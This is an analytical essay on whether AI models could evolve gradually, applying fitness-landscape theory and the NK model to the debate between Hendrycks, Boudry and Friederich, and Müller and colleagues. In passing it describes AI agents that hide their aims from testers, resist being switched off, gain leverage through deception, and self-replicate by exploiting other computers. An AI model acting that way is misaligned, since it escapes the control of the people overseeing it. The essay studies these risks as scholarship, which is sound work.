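# Fitness Landscape Smoothness and Gradual Evolution in AI Models

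## Why gradual adaptation needs a smooth fitness landscape

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness, or reproductive success, to every possible variant of something that reproduces. Variants that are one change apart are neighbours. The landscape is smooth if neighbours mostly have similar fitness, and a population can then climb it through a series of slight improvements. On a rugged landscape, neighbours often differ widely in fitness, so a small step may ruin a good variant. A climbing population also soon reaches a local peak, a variant fitter than all its neighbours, though fitter variants may exist farther away.

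Biologists devised the idea of a fitness landscape for organisms, but AI models also have something like a family tree. Developers usually adjust, combine and rebuild existing models rather than start from nothing. Customers and other developers take up some of the results, which become starting points for the next round. Natural selection has built complex, well-adapted organisms through many small inherited changes. Whether a similar process could do the same for AI models depends partly on whether their landscape is smooth, meaning that small changes to a model mostly make small differences to its competitive success (how much people use it, copy it or build on it relative to its rivals).

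### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual account of natural selection leaves out the shape of the fitness landscape. Its most cited short version, from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin's *Adaptation* (1978), has three principles. Individuals within a species differ from one another. These differences are in some way heritable, so offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin held that the three principles together are necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection.

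Lewontin's earlier version of the conditions, from 1970, required fitness itself to be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith explained why this requirement is too strong. Suppose that tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and that height runs in families, but that everyone in the next generation reproduces equally well. The population still becomes taller, because children inherited their parents' height even though they did not inherit their fitness.

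These conditions are easy to meet, and a population of AI models arguably meets them. Models differ, an adjusted copy resembles its original more than it resembles a competitor's product, and people copy some models far more than others. Selection can still occur when engineers are involved. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, as some summaries do. In his view, selection can act on variation that already leans towards improvement, though it may then explain less of the outcome. He also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology.

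Meeting the conditions guarantees change, but not adaptation. Lewontin stressed that his three principles do not address how well organisms come to fit their surroundings. He illustrated this with an imaginary population of 100 insects, each needing one unit of a limited food supply. If a mutation doubles the number of eggs its carriers lay without affecting how they use food, the new type replaces the old one. The adult population stays at 100, and the only difference is that twice as many young die before adulthood. If a mutation instead doubles the efficiency with which its carriers use food, the new type also takes over, but the population settles at 200. Selection favoured both mutations, yet Lewontin saw no general sense in which either population had become better adapted. Having more young, for example, gives some protection against a sudden change in temperature, but also means more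 victims in an epidemic among the young.

A further gap matters more for AI. Selection sorts the variants that exist. To build an eye or a wing, it has to work in many rounds, each starting from the result of the last, so it needs a supply of variants slightly better than the current one. The philosopher Kim Sterelny explains the reasoning in his part of a set of reviews, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). A large undirected change to a working organism will almost certainly harm it, while a small one has a reasonable chance of improving it, so complex adaptations have to grow by increments. Inheritance must be faithful enough to preserve each increment, and similar organisms must have similar fitness. Sterelny's example is Nilsson and Pelger's well-known model of eye evolution, which assumes that each small gain in visual resolution brings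 a small gain in fitness. If that assumption failed, there would be trenches of low fitness between a rudimentary eye and a better one, and selection would keep the population from crossing them.

### Continuity and quasi-independence

Lewontin had reached the same requirement by starting from the fact that adaptation happens and asking what must be true of the world to allow it. Fish have fins, whales and seals have flippers and flukes, penguins have paddles, and sea snakes have become flat from side to side. These unrelated lineages have evolved similar solutions to the problem of moving through water. To explain this by selection for swimming, a biologist has to assume that a change in limb shape alters swimming and leaves everything else more or less unchanged. Lewontin thought this assumption was often doubtful. A zebra with longer leg bones may run faster, but the bones may also break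 more easily or take more energy to grow, and lions may eat mainly old and injured zebras that would die soon whatever their speed. Still, the assumption must hold often enough for selection to have produced the fins and flippers.

Lewontin concluded that gradual adaptation is possible only under two conditions. The first is continuity, meaning that "small changes in a characteristic must result in only small changes in ecological relations". A very slight change in the shape of a fin must not transform sexual recognition or make the fish suddenly attractive to new predators. The second is quasi-independence, meaning that a characteristic can change in many alternative ways, so that at least some of them improve it without altering other characteristics in ways that cancel the benefit. Lewontin called these the most fundamental characteristics of the evolutionary process and thought that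 organisms as we know them could not exist without them.

In AI, continuity would fail if a small change to a model sometimes made it useless to its customers. Quasi-independence would fail if, for example, every way of improving a model's programming skill damaged another skill that customers wanted just as much.

### Wright's picture and Godfrey-Smith's C

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the image of a landscape in 1932, before Lewontin's article. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2008), in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, describe its simplest form as a mapping from an entity's characteristics to its fitness, with fitness as the height. Selection then resembles a hill-climbing procedure that moves a population to higher ground. Populations mostly sit at or near peaks, but not necessarily the highest ones, because reaching a higher peak may mean first crossing a valley.

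The same paper lists ways in which the picture misleads, and two of them apply to AI. First, a drawing can show only two horizontal directions, while real organisms vary in a vast number, so people who reason from the drawing tend to oversimplify the problem. Large neural networks vary in billions of directions. Second, the drawing makes the landscape look fixed, but for most traits, fitness depends on what other organisms are doing. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith suggest a waterbed as a better image, because its height at any point depends on who is standing elsewhere on it. The competitive success of AI models also depends on other models, since a model can lose users to a new rival without changing.

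In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith turned smoothness into a scale. Earlier theorists had looked for a list of conditions that a population either meets or fails. He placed populations in a space with several dimensions, where one corner holds the paradigm Darwinian populations, those that show the features behind cumulative adaptation strongly, and the regions away from it hold marginal ones, which show the features weakly or in part. (Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have since applied the framework to AI.) The dimensions he named are these:

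- H, the fidelity of heredity: how reliably offspring resemble their parents.
- V, the abundance of variation: how much the members of the population differ.
- α, competitive interaction: how far one member's reproductive success reduces that of the others.
- S, dependence on intrinsic character: how far differences in reproduction come from what the individuals are like, as opposed to where they happen to be or whether lightning strikes them.
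- C, continuity: the degree to which similar variants have similar fitness.

C is the smoothness of the landscape. When C is high, a small change in an organism's characteristics changes its fitness only slightly, whereas when C is low, a small change can have a large effect on fitness. According to Burian's (2010) review, also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, most changes in intrinsic character in the paradigm corner make only incremental changes in fitness. An occasional exception, such as a lethal mutation, doesn't disrupt the process, because selection removes it and the other variants remain.

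C differs slightly from the continuity that Lewontin described. He meant that small changes in a characteristic cause only small changes in the organism's relations with its environment, while C requires that they cause only small changes in reproductive success. For example, a slightly faster zebra may have a slightly better chance of escaping any given chase. That meets Lewontin's condition, but whether it meets C also depends on how much that chance affects the number of foals the zebra has.

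O'Connor (2012), in another review of the book, doubts that a single number can describe a whole landscape. She imagines one population whose landscape is moderately continuous throughout, and another whose landscape is half perfectly flat and half rugged. Averaging could give both the same C, though they would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith had anticipated difficulties of measurement, so he scored populations only as high, intermediate or low. O'Connor points out that this does not solve her problem, because there is no obvious reason to call either of her two populations the higher one. Her objection has some force for AI models, whose landscapes might be smooth in one region and rugged in the next. It is a reason to ask where and for which changes a landscape is smooth, and to be wary of an overall score.

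### The NK model

A mathematical model makes it easier to see how ruggedness hinders adaptation. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) treats adaptation as a walk through a space of entities. Each entity has many neighbours one mutation away, and the walk moves to fitter ones. The NK model, which Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed in the late 1980s, generates landscapes for such walks and lets the modeller choose how rugged they are.

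In the NK model, a genome is a string of N binary digits, one for each gene. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own digit and on the digits of K other genes. For each gene, the modeller draws a random contribution for every combination of these K+1 digits. The genome's fitness is the sum or average of its genes' contributions. K therefore measures how much the genes interact, which biologists call epistasis. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) describes the landscape as smooth with a single peak when there is no interaction, and more rugged as K grows.

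With N = 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible genomes. If K = 0, each gene has one digit that is better than the other, whatever the rest of the genome is. A genome with any wrong digit can improve by flipping it, so the only peak is the genome with all ten digits right, and no genome is more than ten flips from it. If K = 9, the largest possible value, every contribution depends on all ten digits, so a single flip replaces all ten contributions with new random numbers. The fitness of a genome is then unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours. Biologists call this extreme the House of Cards.

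The correlation between the fitness of neighbours puts a number on the difference. One flip affects K+1 contributions on average: the gene's own, and those of the K genes that depend on it. Each affected contribution gives way to an independent random number, and the difference between two independent numbers with variance σ² has variance 2σ². The variance of the change in fitness is therefore 2(K+1)σ², which is the value that *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) gives for the case where fitness is the sum of the contributions. The fitness of a whole genome has variance Nσ². For two quantities of equal variance, the correlation is one minus the variance of their difference divided by twice the variance of either:

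1 − 2(K+1)σ² / 2Nσ² = 1 − (K+1)/N

With N = 10, this is 0.9 for K = 0, 0.5 for K = 4, and 0 for K = 9.

A genome is a local peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. At the rugged extreme, all fitness values are independent, so each of these N+1 genomes is equally likely to be the fittest. The chance that a given genome is a peak is therefore 1/(N+1), and the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N+1), which *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) also reports. For N = 10 and K = 9, this is 1024/11, or about 93, so on average one genome in eleven is a peak, where gradual adaptation stops.

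At K = 9, a genome picked at random has on average five fitter neighbours among its ten. Each move to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour roughly halves the share of genomes that are fitter still, so the expected number of fitter neighbours falls to about two and a half, then to a little over one, and the climb ends after about three moves. At K = 0, a random genome has about five wrong digits and needs about five moves, but those moves lead to the best of the 1,024 genomes. The contrast is greater for longer genomes. With N = 1,000, the climb takes about 500 moves on the smooth landscape and about ten on the fully rugged one.

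In the set of reviews by Dennett and colleagues, Daniel Dennett explains that when continuity (C) is very low, no hill-climbing paths lead to the best arrangements, and populations get stuck on poor ones. This fits the model better than the review of Godfrey-Smith's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, which describes adaptive evolution as no longer possible once C is low. That seems too strong, since even the House of Cards allows a few improving steps. Selection still works on a rugged landscape, but only until no improving steps are left.

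In the model, a landscape can also have many peaks even when neighbouring genomes have highly correlated fitness. Suppose that 1,000 genes are divided into 100 blocks of ten, with complete interaction inside each block and none between blocks. K is still 9, but a flip affects only ten of the 1,000 contributions, so the correlation between neighbours is 0.99. By that measure the landscape is very smooth. Yet each block is a small House of Cards landscape with about 93 peaks, and any combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole, so the expected total is about 93¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹⁷. A climber would make some 300 improving moves, a few in each block, and then stop well short of the best genome. For a system with a great many parts, finding that small changes have small effects is good evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show how far a climb could go.

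The fitness landscapes of organisms appear to lie between the extremes. *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) treats the House of Cards mainly as a baseline for comparison, because closely related real genotypes will have correlated fitness. The landscapes that biologists had measured by then showed some interaction between genes, but they were far from uncorrelated and closer to one large slope with limited roughness. This evidence is thin because experiments cover very few of the enormous number of possible sequences, but it agrees with Lewontin's inference from fins and flippers.

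### How developers make and change AI models

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its architecture is the set of operations in the calculation and the way they connect. Its weights are the numbers that the operations use, and a large language model has billions of them. Two networks with the same architecture can behave differently if their weights differ.

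Training finds a network's weights, usually starting from random values. The training program runs examples through the network and computes the loss, an error score. For a language model, the loss is high when the network assigned a low probability to the word that came next. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a very large number of times.

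Training has its own landscape, which assigns a loss to every setting of the weights. It differs from the fitness landscape because loss measures error on a set of examples, while fitness here means competitive success among users and developers. Successful training also does not show that the fitness landscape is smooth. Training relies on a small enough change in the weights having a small, predictable effect on the loss. Continuity in Godfrey-Smith's sense concerns steps of the size that developers actually take from one model to the next, which can be much larger.

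Developers can make a new model from old ones in several ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as medical questions with good answers, so the new model inherits the old one's weights as its starting point. Model merging combines the weights of existing models, usually by averaging each weight with its counterpart, so the new model has two or more parents. In retraining, the developer runs the training again from fresh random weights, usually after changing the data, the architecture or the settings of the training program. The retrained model inherits its predecessor's design and training recipe but not its weights, so any gradual improvement has to accumulate in the design and recipe.

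### Three links from a change to competitive success

A developer's change to a model's weights or design affects the model's competitive success only by altering its behaviour and its capability, meaning how well it performs tasks. Similarly, a mutation alters an organism's genotype, which alters its traits and, through them, its number of offspring.

One link can be smooth while another is rugged. If a developer retrains a model and changes only the random starting weights, the change is as small as a retraining change can be, yet almost every final weight may be different. The link from the change to the weights is then rugged, but the two networks may still behave much alike, in which case the difference in weights has little further effect. In another case, a fine-tuned model is very slightly better than its parent at every task, so the links up to capability are smooth. But if customers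 all buy whichever model is best, that slight difference could decide whether a model gets the whole market or none of it. A large gain in capability can also leave competitive success unchanged if no customer needs the skill, just as extra speed doesn't help a zebra survive if lions eat only the old and the injured.

If all the links are smooth, the whole chain is smooth too, but their effects on the size of a change multiply. If each of three links triples the relative size of a difference, a 1 per cent change at the start becomes a 27 per cent change at the end. If one link is rugged, the whole chain usually is too, unless a later link absorbs the jumps. A study of one link is therefore not evidence about the others. For example, if researchers disturb a network's weights and the loss barely moves, that is evidence about the link from weights to the part of behaviour that the loss measures,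 but not about how customers respond. Similarly, a sales figure can show a jump in competitive success without showing which link produced it.

### Neighbours depend on the kind of change

Which variants are neighbours in a landscape depends on the variation operator, the process that produces new variants from old ones. In the NK model, the operator flips one digit. The fitness values don't determine the choice of operator, and *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road* states that the definition of a local optimum is relative to the neighbourhood.

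Whether a landscape is smooth depends on which changes count as a single step. For example, a dial might have sixteen positions, numbered 0 to 15, with fitness highest at 8 and falling steadily on either side. If each step moves the dial by one position, the landscape is smooth and has one peak, so a search that accepts only improvements will reach 8 from anywhere. If a computer instead stores the position as four binary digits and each step flips one digit, the same search can get stuck at 7. Position 7 is 0111, and its neighbours are 0110, 0101, 0011 and 1111, which are positions 6, 5, 3 and 15, all farther from 8 than 7 is. Position 8 is 1000, four flips away. Position 7 is therefore a local peak, although the fitness of every position has not changed.

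The size of the step matters in the same way. On the smoothest NK landscape, with N = 10 and K = 0, an operator that flips d digits at once replaces d of the ten contributions, so the correlation between parent and offspring is 1 − d/10. The correlation is 0.9 with one flip, 0.7 with three and 0 with ten, so for an operator that flips all ten digits, even this landscape is as unpredictable as the House of Cards. In a related point about biology, Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith observe that a landscape with many peaks at a coarse grain of analysis may show a single peak within a small region.

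Knowledge can alter the neighbourhood too. If somebody knew the fitness of all 1,024 genomes, they could line them up in order of fitness and move along the line, and even the K = 9 landscape would become a single slope. Nobody has such knowledge of organisms or of AI models, but partial knowledge has a weaker effect of the same sort. Variation is blind when changes are made without regard to their likely benefit, and directed when someone chooses changes because they expect them to help. An engineer with a fair idea of what will help can get from one good design to another that blind small changes would almost never reach, and that random long jumps would reach only by luck. Human culture contains many such extra moves. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* extends the mathematics of landscapes to cultural change by adding modularisation, communication and collaboration,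 which genetic systems lack.

The methods of changing AI models are variation operators, and they define different neighbourhoods over the same models. Random noise moves a model to a nearby point in weight space, in no particular direction. Fine-tuning also starts from the model's current weights but moves them in directions that lower the loss on the new data. Merging can move a model halfway to another that fine-tuning would have taken a long time to reach. Under retraining, two models are neighbours if their training recipes differ by a single line, though their weights may have nothing in common. Two models can therefore be one step apart by retraining but too far apart for random noise to connect them in practice, and a developer who finds one kind of step safe has learned little about the others.

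## Designed leaps or small steps: the opposed views

The debate about how AI models evolve grew out of the question of whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it probably will. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, that AI development is too unlike natural selection in the wild for his conclusion to follow, partly because AI may advance through large designed leaps. Two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) gave a warning closer to Hendrycks's in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026.

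The opposed views differ on how large the steps in AI development are, how far foresight guides them, and who decides which systems survive. Step size and foresight are most relevant to gradual adaptation, but the debate has mostly been about who decides.

### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects variation because individuals will fine-tune a general model as a personal assistant, armies will want AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) for defence, and companies will want agents that maximise profit. He expects differences in fitness because people will copy accurate, efficient and adaptable agents more than others, and because companies with inferior products often imitate the leader.

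Hendrycks's retention condition is very easy to meet. A new version only needs some similarity to the one before it, whether through copying, adjusting parameters, imitation, or one AI designing another. Even training from scratch counts, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked. He supports this with the Price equation, a formula for how a trait's average value changes between generations. It requires successive generations to resemble each other, but nothing has to copy itself.

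Hendrycks illustrates the process with web browsers. Early browsers such as Mosaic displayed simple static pages, and later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers. Google's Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its successor on the same underlying technology as Chrome. He describes browsers as changing weekly through bug fixes and undergoing larger changes from year to year. He claims that selection operates whether the steps are large or small, as long as something carries over, and that it could operate very fast, since many AI generations might fit into minutes while a human generation takes decades.

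Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and others will adopt agents like it. Hendrycks expects competition to reward many relaxed rules like this one, and also to push companies to give agents more autonomy.

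### What this argument needs from the landscape

The example of the two companies works even if the rest of the landscape is completely rugged, because both variants already exist and selection only changes their proportions. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have the looser instruction and each leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than a strict agent does. The ratio of loose to strict agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The two types are equally common once 1.1ᵗ = 99, which takes about 48 generations.

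Other parts of Hendrycks's forecast may depend on continuity, meaning that similar variants mostly have similar fitness. An agent that hides its aims from careful testers, gathers resources and makes itself hard to switch off needs several complicated traits that work together. Training might produce these traits directly, or a designer might build them in, but selection would need continuity to assemble them step by step.

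Hendrycks assumes continuity here without arguing for it. In discussing the three conditions, he shows that AIs will differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, but he doesn't address whether similar AIs will spread at similar rates. He does cite Fisher's fundamental theorem, which he states as the rate of adaptation being proportional to variation. But the theorem describes how selection acts on the variation a population already has, and it doesn't guarantee that the next round of changes will include any improvements.

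He also predicts that AI agents will "gradually become cheaper and more capable". AIs are already becoming more competent at specific tasks, he argues, which makes steady improvement more plausible than a single system suddenly becoming able to do everything. This is a reasonable inference about overall progress, but it doesn't show that small changes to a model have small effects. Capability could also rise steadily through a long series of expensive redesigns, with many failures that nobody outside the laboratory sees.

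Hendrycks's broad definition of retention widens the gap between being subject to natural selection and being able to improve by small steps. In the most rugged NK model, neighbouring genomes closely resemble each other, but their fitness values are unrelated. A retrained AI could likewise keep nearly all of its predecessor's training recipe and still perform far better or worse. Hendrycks would be right that natural selection applies to a population of such AIs, but it would not get far by small steps.

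### The case for designed leaps

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that these conditions are minimal and that Hendrycks draws conclusions that hold only for strongly Darwinian populations. Using Godfrey-Smith's framework, they point to marginal cases that nobody would expect to behave like evolving animals. For example, empires grow and shrink according to their fitness without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation. They also say Hendrycks does not make clear whether mutations in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers, or whether they would be tiny or very large.

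They suggest that AI may evolve through "wholesale replacements and large 'leaps' that are designed from scratch", whereas organisms mostly move across a landscape by small variations and recombinations. They think this could happen whether the designers are human engineers or AI systems that improve themselves. Their reason is that engineers understand AI systems well enough, though imperfectly, to predict some of the effects of a change. They give the example of aircraft design, which has advanced partly by trial and error and partly through explicit knowledge of physical laws and aerodynamics.

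Under natural selection, every intermediate form must survive and reproduce. An engineer who can calculate the lift of a new wing doesn't need a series of aircraft between the old wing and the new one, each able to fly and find buyers. If AI developers can work this way, a valley of useless designs between two good ones is no great obstacle.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow from one another and from older systems that are not direct ancestors of their own. In paradigm Darwinian populations, offspring inherit from a few parents, and the lineages form a branching tree. Heavy borrowing connects separate branches, which they think makes natural selection a less useful explanation. They acknowledge that bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, so this is a difference of degree.

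Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligence can guide both variation and selection, since developers choose which changes to try and which of the resulting systems to keep. They consider guided selection more consequential, because intelligent selectors affect the outcome even when the variation is random.

The case for leaps has two weaknesses. The paper says that AI may change by leaps, but it doesn't count how often developers replace a system and how often they modify one. It also says that products in markets are sometimes designed from scratch but "much more often they form lineages of descent" going back to earlier products. A lineage can include large modifications, so this doesn't contradict the case for leaps, but it does make design from scratch look like the exception.

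Opacity also weakens the argument from foresight. Boudry and Friederich accept that deep learning systems are largely opaque to the engineers who build them and often produce results nobody anticipated. They compare this with plant and animal breeding before genetics, and with mutagenesis, in which plant breeders use radiation to cause random mutations and then look for useful ones. Engineering of this kind relies more on trial and error than on forethought, and a large change whose effects the engineer cannot predict is much like a large mutation. Boudry and Friederich answer that people would still be doing the selecting. This defends their conclusion about selfishness but does little to support the claim about leaps.

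They list a relatively smooth landscape among the features of paradigm Darwinian populations, but they never argue that the landscape of AI models is rugged. Their claims concern the size of the steps and the foresight behind them. A developer might take large steps even across a smooth landscape because they are quicker, so a history of bold redesigns would not show that small changes fail.

### Their footnote on large mutations

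Boudry and Friederich qualify the contrast with organisms in a footnote. They note that a point mutation, a change to one letter of the genome, can sometimes have a large effect on the body. For example, an animal can grow an extra limb because of a mutation in a Hox gene, one of the genes that control where body parts develop in an embryo. They add that large genetic changes, such as the duplication of a whole chromosome, also happen occasionally but are not typical.

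The footnote separates the size of an inherited change from the size of its effect. If a leap means a large change in what the offspring is like, organisms leap too, so an abrupt difference between two AI models is no evidence that an un-Darwinian process produced it. But some apparent leaps in AI are small if the term refers to how much the inherited material changes. For example, a developer might change one line of a training recipe and get a model that behaves quite differently. A large inherited change can also have little effect, as when a model retrained from a new random start has very different weights but behaves much like the old one. Whether a model is a "wholesale replacement" therefore depends on whether one compares recipes, weights or behaviour.

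I think the argument survives the concession, but it has to rest on how often large changes work rather than on their size. Unguided large changes are usually harmful, so animals with an extra limb contribute little to adaptation. Engineers' large changes would be different if a much higher proportion of them worked, and foresight would explain why. Evidence could test this version of the argument, which predicts that large changes chosen by engineers should succeed far more often than random changes of similar size and should account for much of the progress in AI.

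### Evolvable AI and recombination

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment without anyone imposing it.

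In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long response to the paper, Maarten Boudry goes through its examples. The breeder scenario covers developers' existing methods of repeatedly varying and selecting whole models or their written instructions. It also covers genetic algorithms, programs from the 1960s onwards that search for solutions by mutating and recombining candidates. On problems with too many combinations to examine, such methods often do better than deliberate design. The examples for the ecosystem scenario include Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and evolutionary arms races, with no human choosing the winners. This is good evidence that evolution can work in a computer. But Tierra's organisms are simple programs in a closed world, so they are weak evidence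 about whether a neural network with billions of weights tolerates small changes.

According to *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), Müller and colleagues argue that adapters, fine-tunes and merges should count as genetic material. These changes vary in size. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what an existing model does, so it can be a modest alteration, whereas a merge may combine two complete models. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks describes another way a model could gain new functions. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that a very different lineage has already evolved, without waiting for the right mutation. A large language model might similarly predict which function it needs to replicate and survive, find code that provides it, and incorporate that code.

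Recombination gives the evolutionary side a good answer to the argument from leaps. It can change a great deal in one step with a fair chance of success, because the new part has already worked somewhere else. It remains cumulative and doesn't need a designer who understands the whole system.

Whether recombination helps depends on modularity, meaning that a part keeps its value when it moves into a different whole. In the NK landscape of 1,000 genes in 100 independent blocks, a population that changes one gene at a time gets stuck far below the best genome. But if its members have the best version of all 100 blocks between them and can exchange whole blocks, they can assemble the best genome, because a block contributes the same amount wherever it is. If every gene interacts with every other, a transplanted block contributes an unpredictable amount and this advantage disappears. Describing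 model merging in genetic terms doesn't establish which of these cases a neural network resembles. The comparison assumes that combining two working models usually gives a working model, and only experiments on models can show that.

Müller and colleagues come close to the question of continuity in a passage that Boudry quotes. They suggest that the critical milestone may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve towards still greater complexity, more than the arrival of human-level intelligence. This implies that a system can vary, reproduce and undergo selection but still be too simple to become much more complex through evolution.

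### Variation that is both directed and gradual

Some recent systems fit neither picture neatly. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on sets of programming problems. Boudry disagrees with the PNAS paper about whether this brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. He points out that humans chose the tests and the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. For the question of step size, it matters more that the system combines directed variation with cumulative selection. The language model's changes are informed guesses about what might help, and each success becomes a starting point for later attempts.

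Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare mechanisms of this kind mathematically. In their model, each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions. The first action succeeds with probability p in each generation, the second succeeds otherwise, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. The lineage's inherited behaviour is f, the share of its members that choose the first action. If each successful individual has m offspring, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

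log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This has a single peak, at f = p. Near the peak, a lineage with the wrong f loses about (f − p)² / 2p(1 − p) in growth, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. With p = 0.5, a lineage at f = 0.6 loses about 2 per cent of its typical growth per generation, and one at f = 0.7 loses about 8 per cent.

The model then compares three ways of adapting after the environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, selection spreads whichever inherited behaviour does best. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best for further learning. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

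Lo and Zhao assume continuity. The smooth, single-peaked landscape follows from how they set up the two actions and their pay-offs, and they take it from an earlier model of animal and human behaviour, not from measurements of AI systems. The ranking is evidence about speed on a landscape of that shape. On a rugged landscape, an agent that tried several nearby variants and kept only improvements might just reach a poor local peak sooner.

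### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich argue that the domestication of animals and plants is a better analogy for AI development than evolution in the wild. Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. They say AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated, because humans decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly varied copies of itself and competing in the wild.

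Domestication can favour the opposite of selfishness. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, often by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that the result depends on what the breeders want, so they do not take this as proof of safety. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. Animals that escape human control and breed freely become feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that did the same could be a grave danger.

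The domestication analogy fits poorly with Boudry and Friederich's argument about leaps. For most of history, breeders chose among variants whose origin they didn't understand, over many generations, rather than designing new varieties. Such guided selection acting on mostly blind variation needs continuity, just as natural selection does. If small inherited differences had routinely made one puppy tame and its sister savage, nobody could have bred tame dogs gradually. Boudry and Friederich can still hold both views, because guided selection and designed variation are separate in their framework. But the success of domestication is evidence of what small steps can achieve, and it doesn't support the idea that AI will advance by leaps.

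Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, think that the analogy offers false reassurance. They object that farmers selected animals and crops for superficial traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of corn stalks, which made no difference to how easily people could control them. Developers, they argue, are likely to select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that after decades of selection for ability, chess programs play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about general-purpose AI, because skill at chess gives a program no influence over the people who run it, while skill at persuasion or computer security might.

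The underlying issue is whether capability can improve without a loss of control, which is a case of what Lewontin called quasi-independence. If developers can make a model more capable in many different ways, some of which leave it as controllable as before, they can select for both. If nearly every gain in capability reduces control, selection for capability will erode control even though humans do all the selecting. Boudry is right that a capable system need not want to escape, but the objection doesn't assume that it does, because a system could become harder to supervise simply by becoming harder to understand.

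### The exchange in PNAS, July 2026

Boudry wrote a letter to PNAS titled *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in the journal with *Reply to Boudry*. By their account, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as control. In objections that Boudry answers in his longer essay, the PNAS authors accuse him and Friederich of assuming that someone centrally controls how models are copied and modified. Where developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. The authors say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if the original company selects for docility, later users may select for engagement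 or the ability to evade filters.

Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without any conscious plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and their varied tastes made the lineages diverge. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. This is a fair reply to the claim that decentralised selection is blind. It is less reassuring about the overall result, because Boudry and Friederich grant that competition between companies can lead to outcomes that no company intended.

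In a short reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. They argue that deceptive systems gain leverage over people that could help the systems acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. They cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They defend their comparison of a possible AI disaster with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic by arguing that people knew the routes to disaster beforehand and could have restricted them.

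None of these points concerns the shape of the fitness landscape. That omission matters for the self-replication studies, because selection requires differences between copies, and altered copies help only if a reasonable share of them still function. These studies are therefore relevant to whether humans could lose control of AI reproduction, but they don't show whether a population of escaped AIs would adapt much afterwards.

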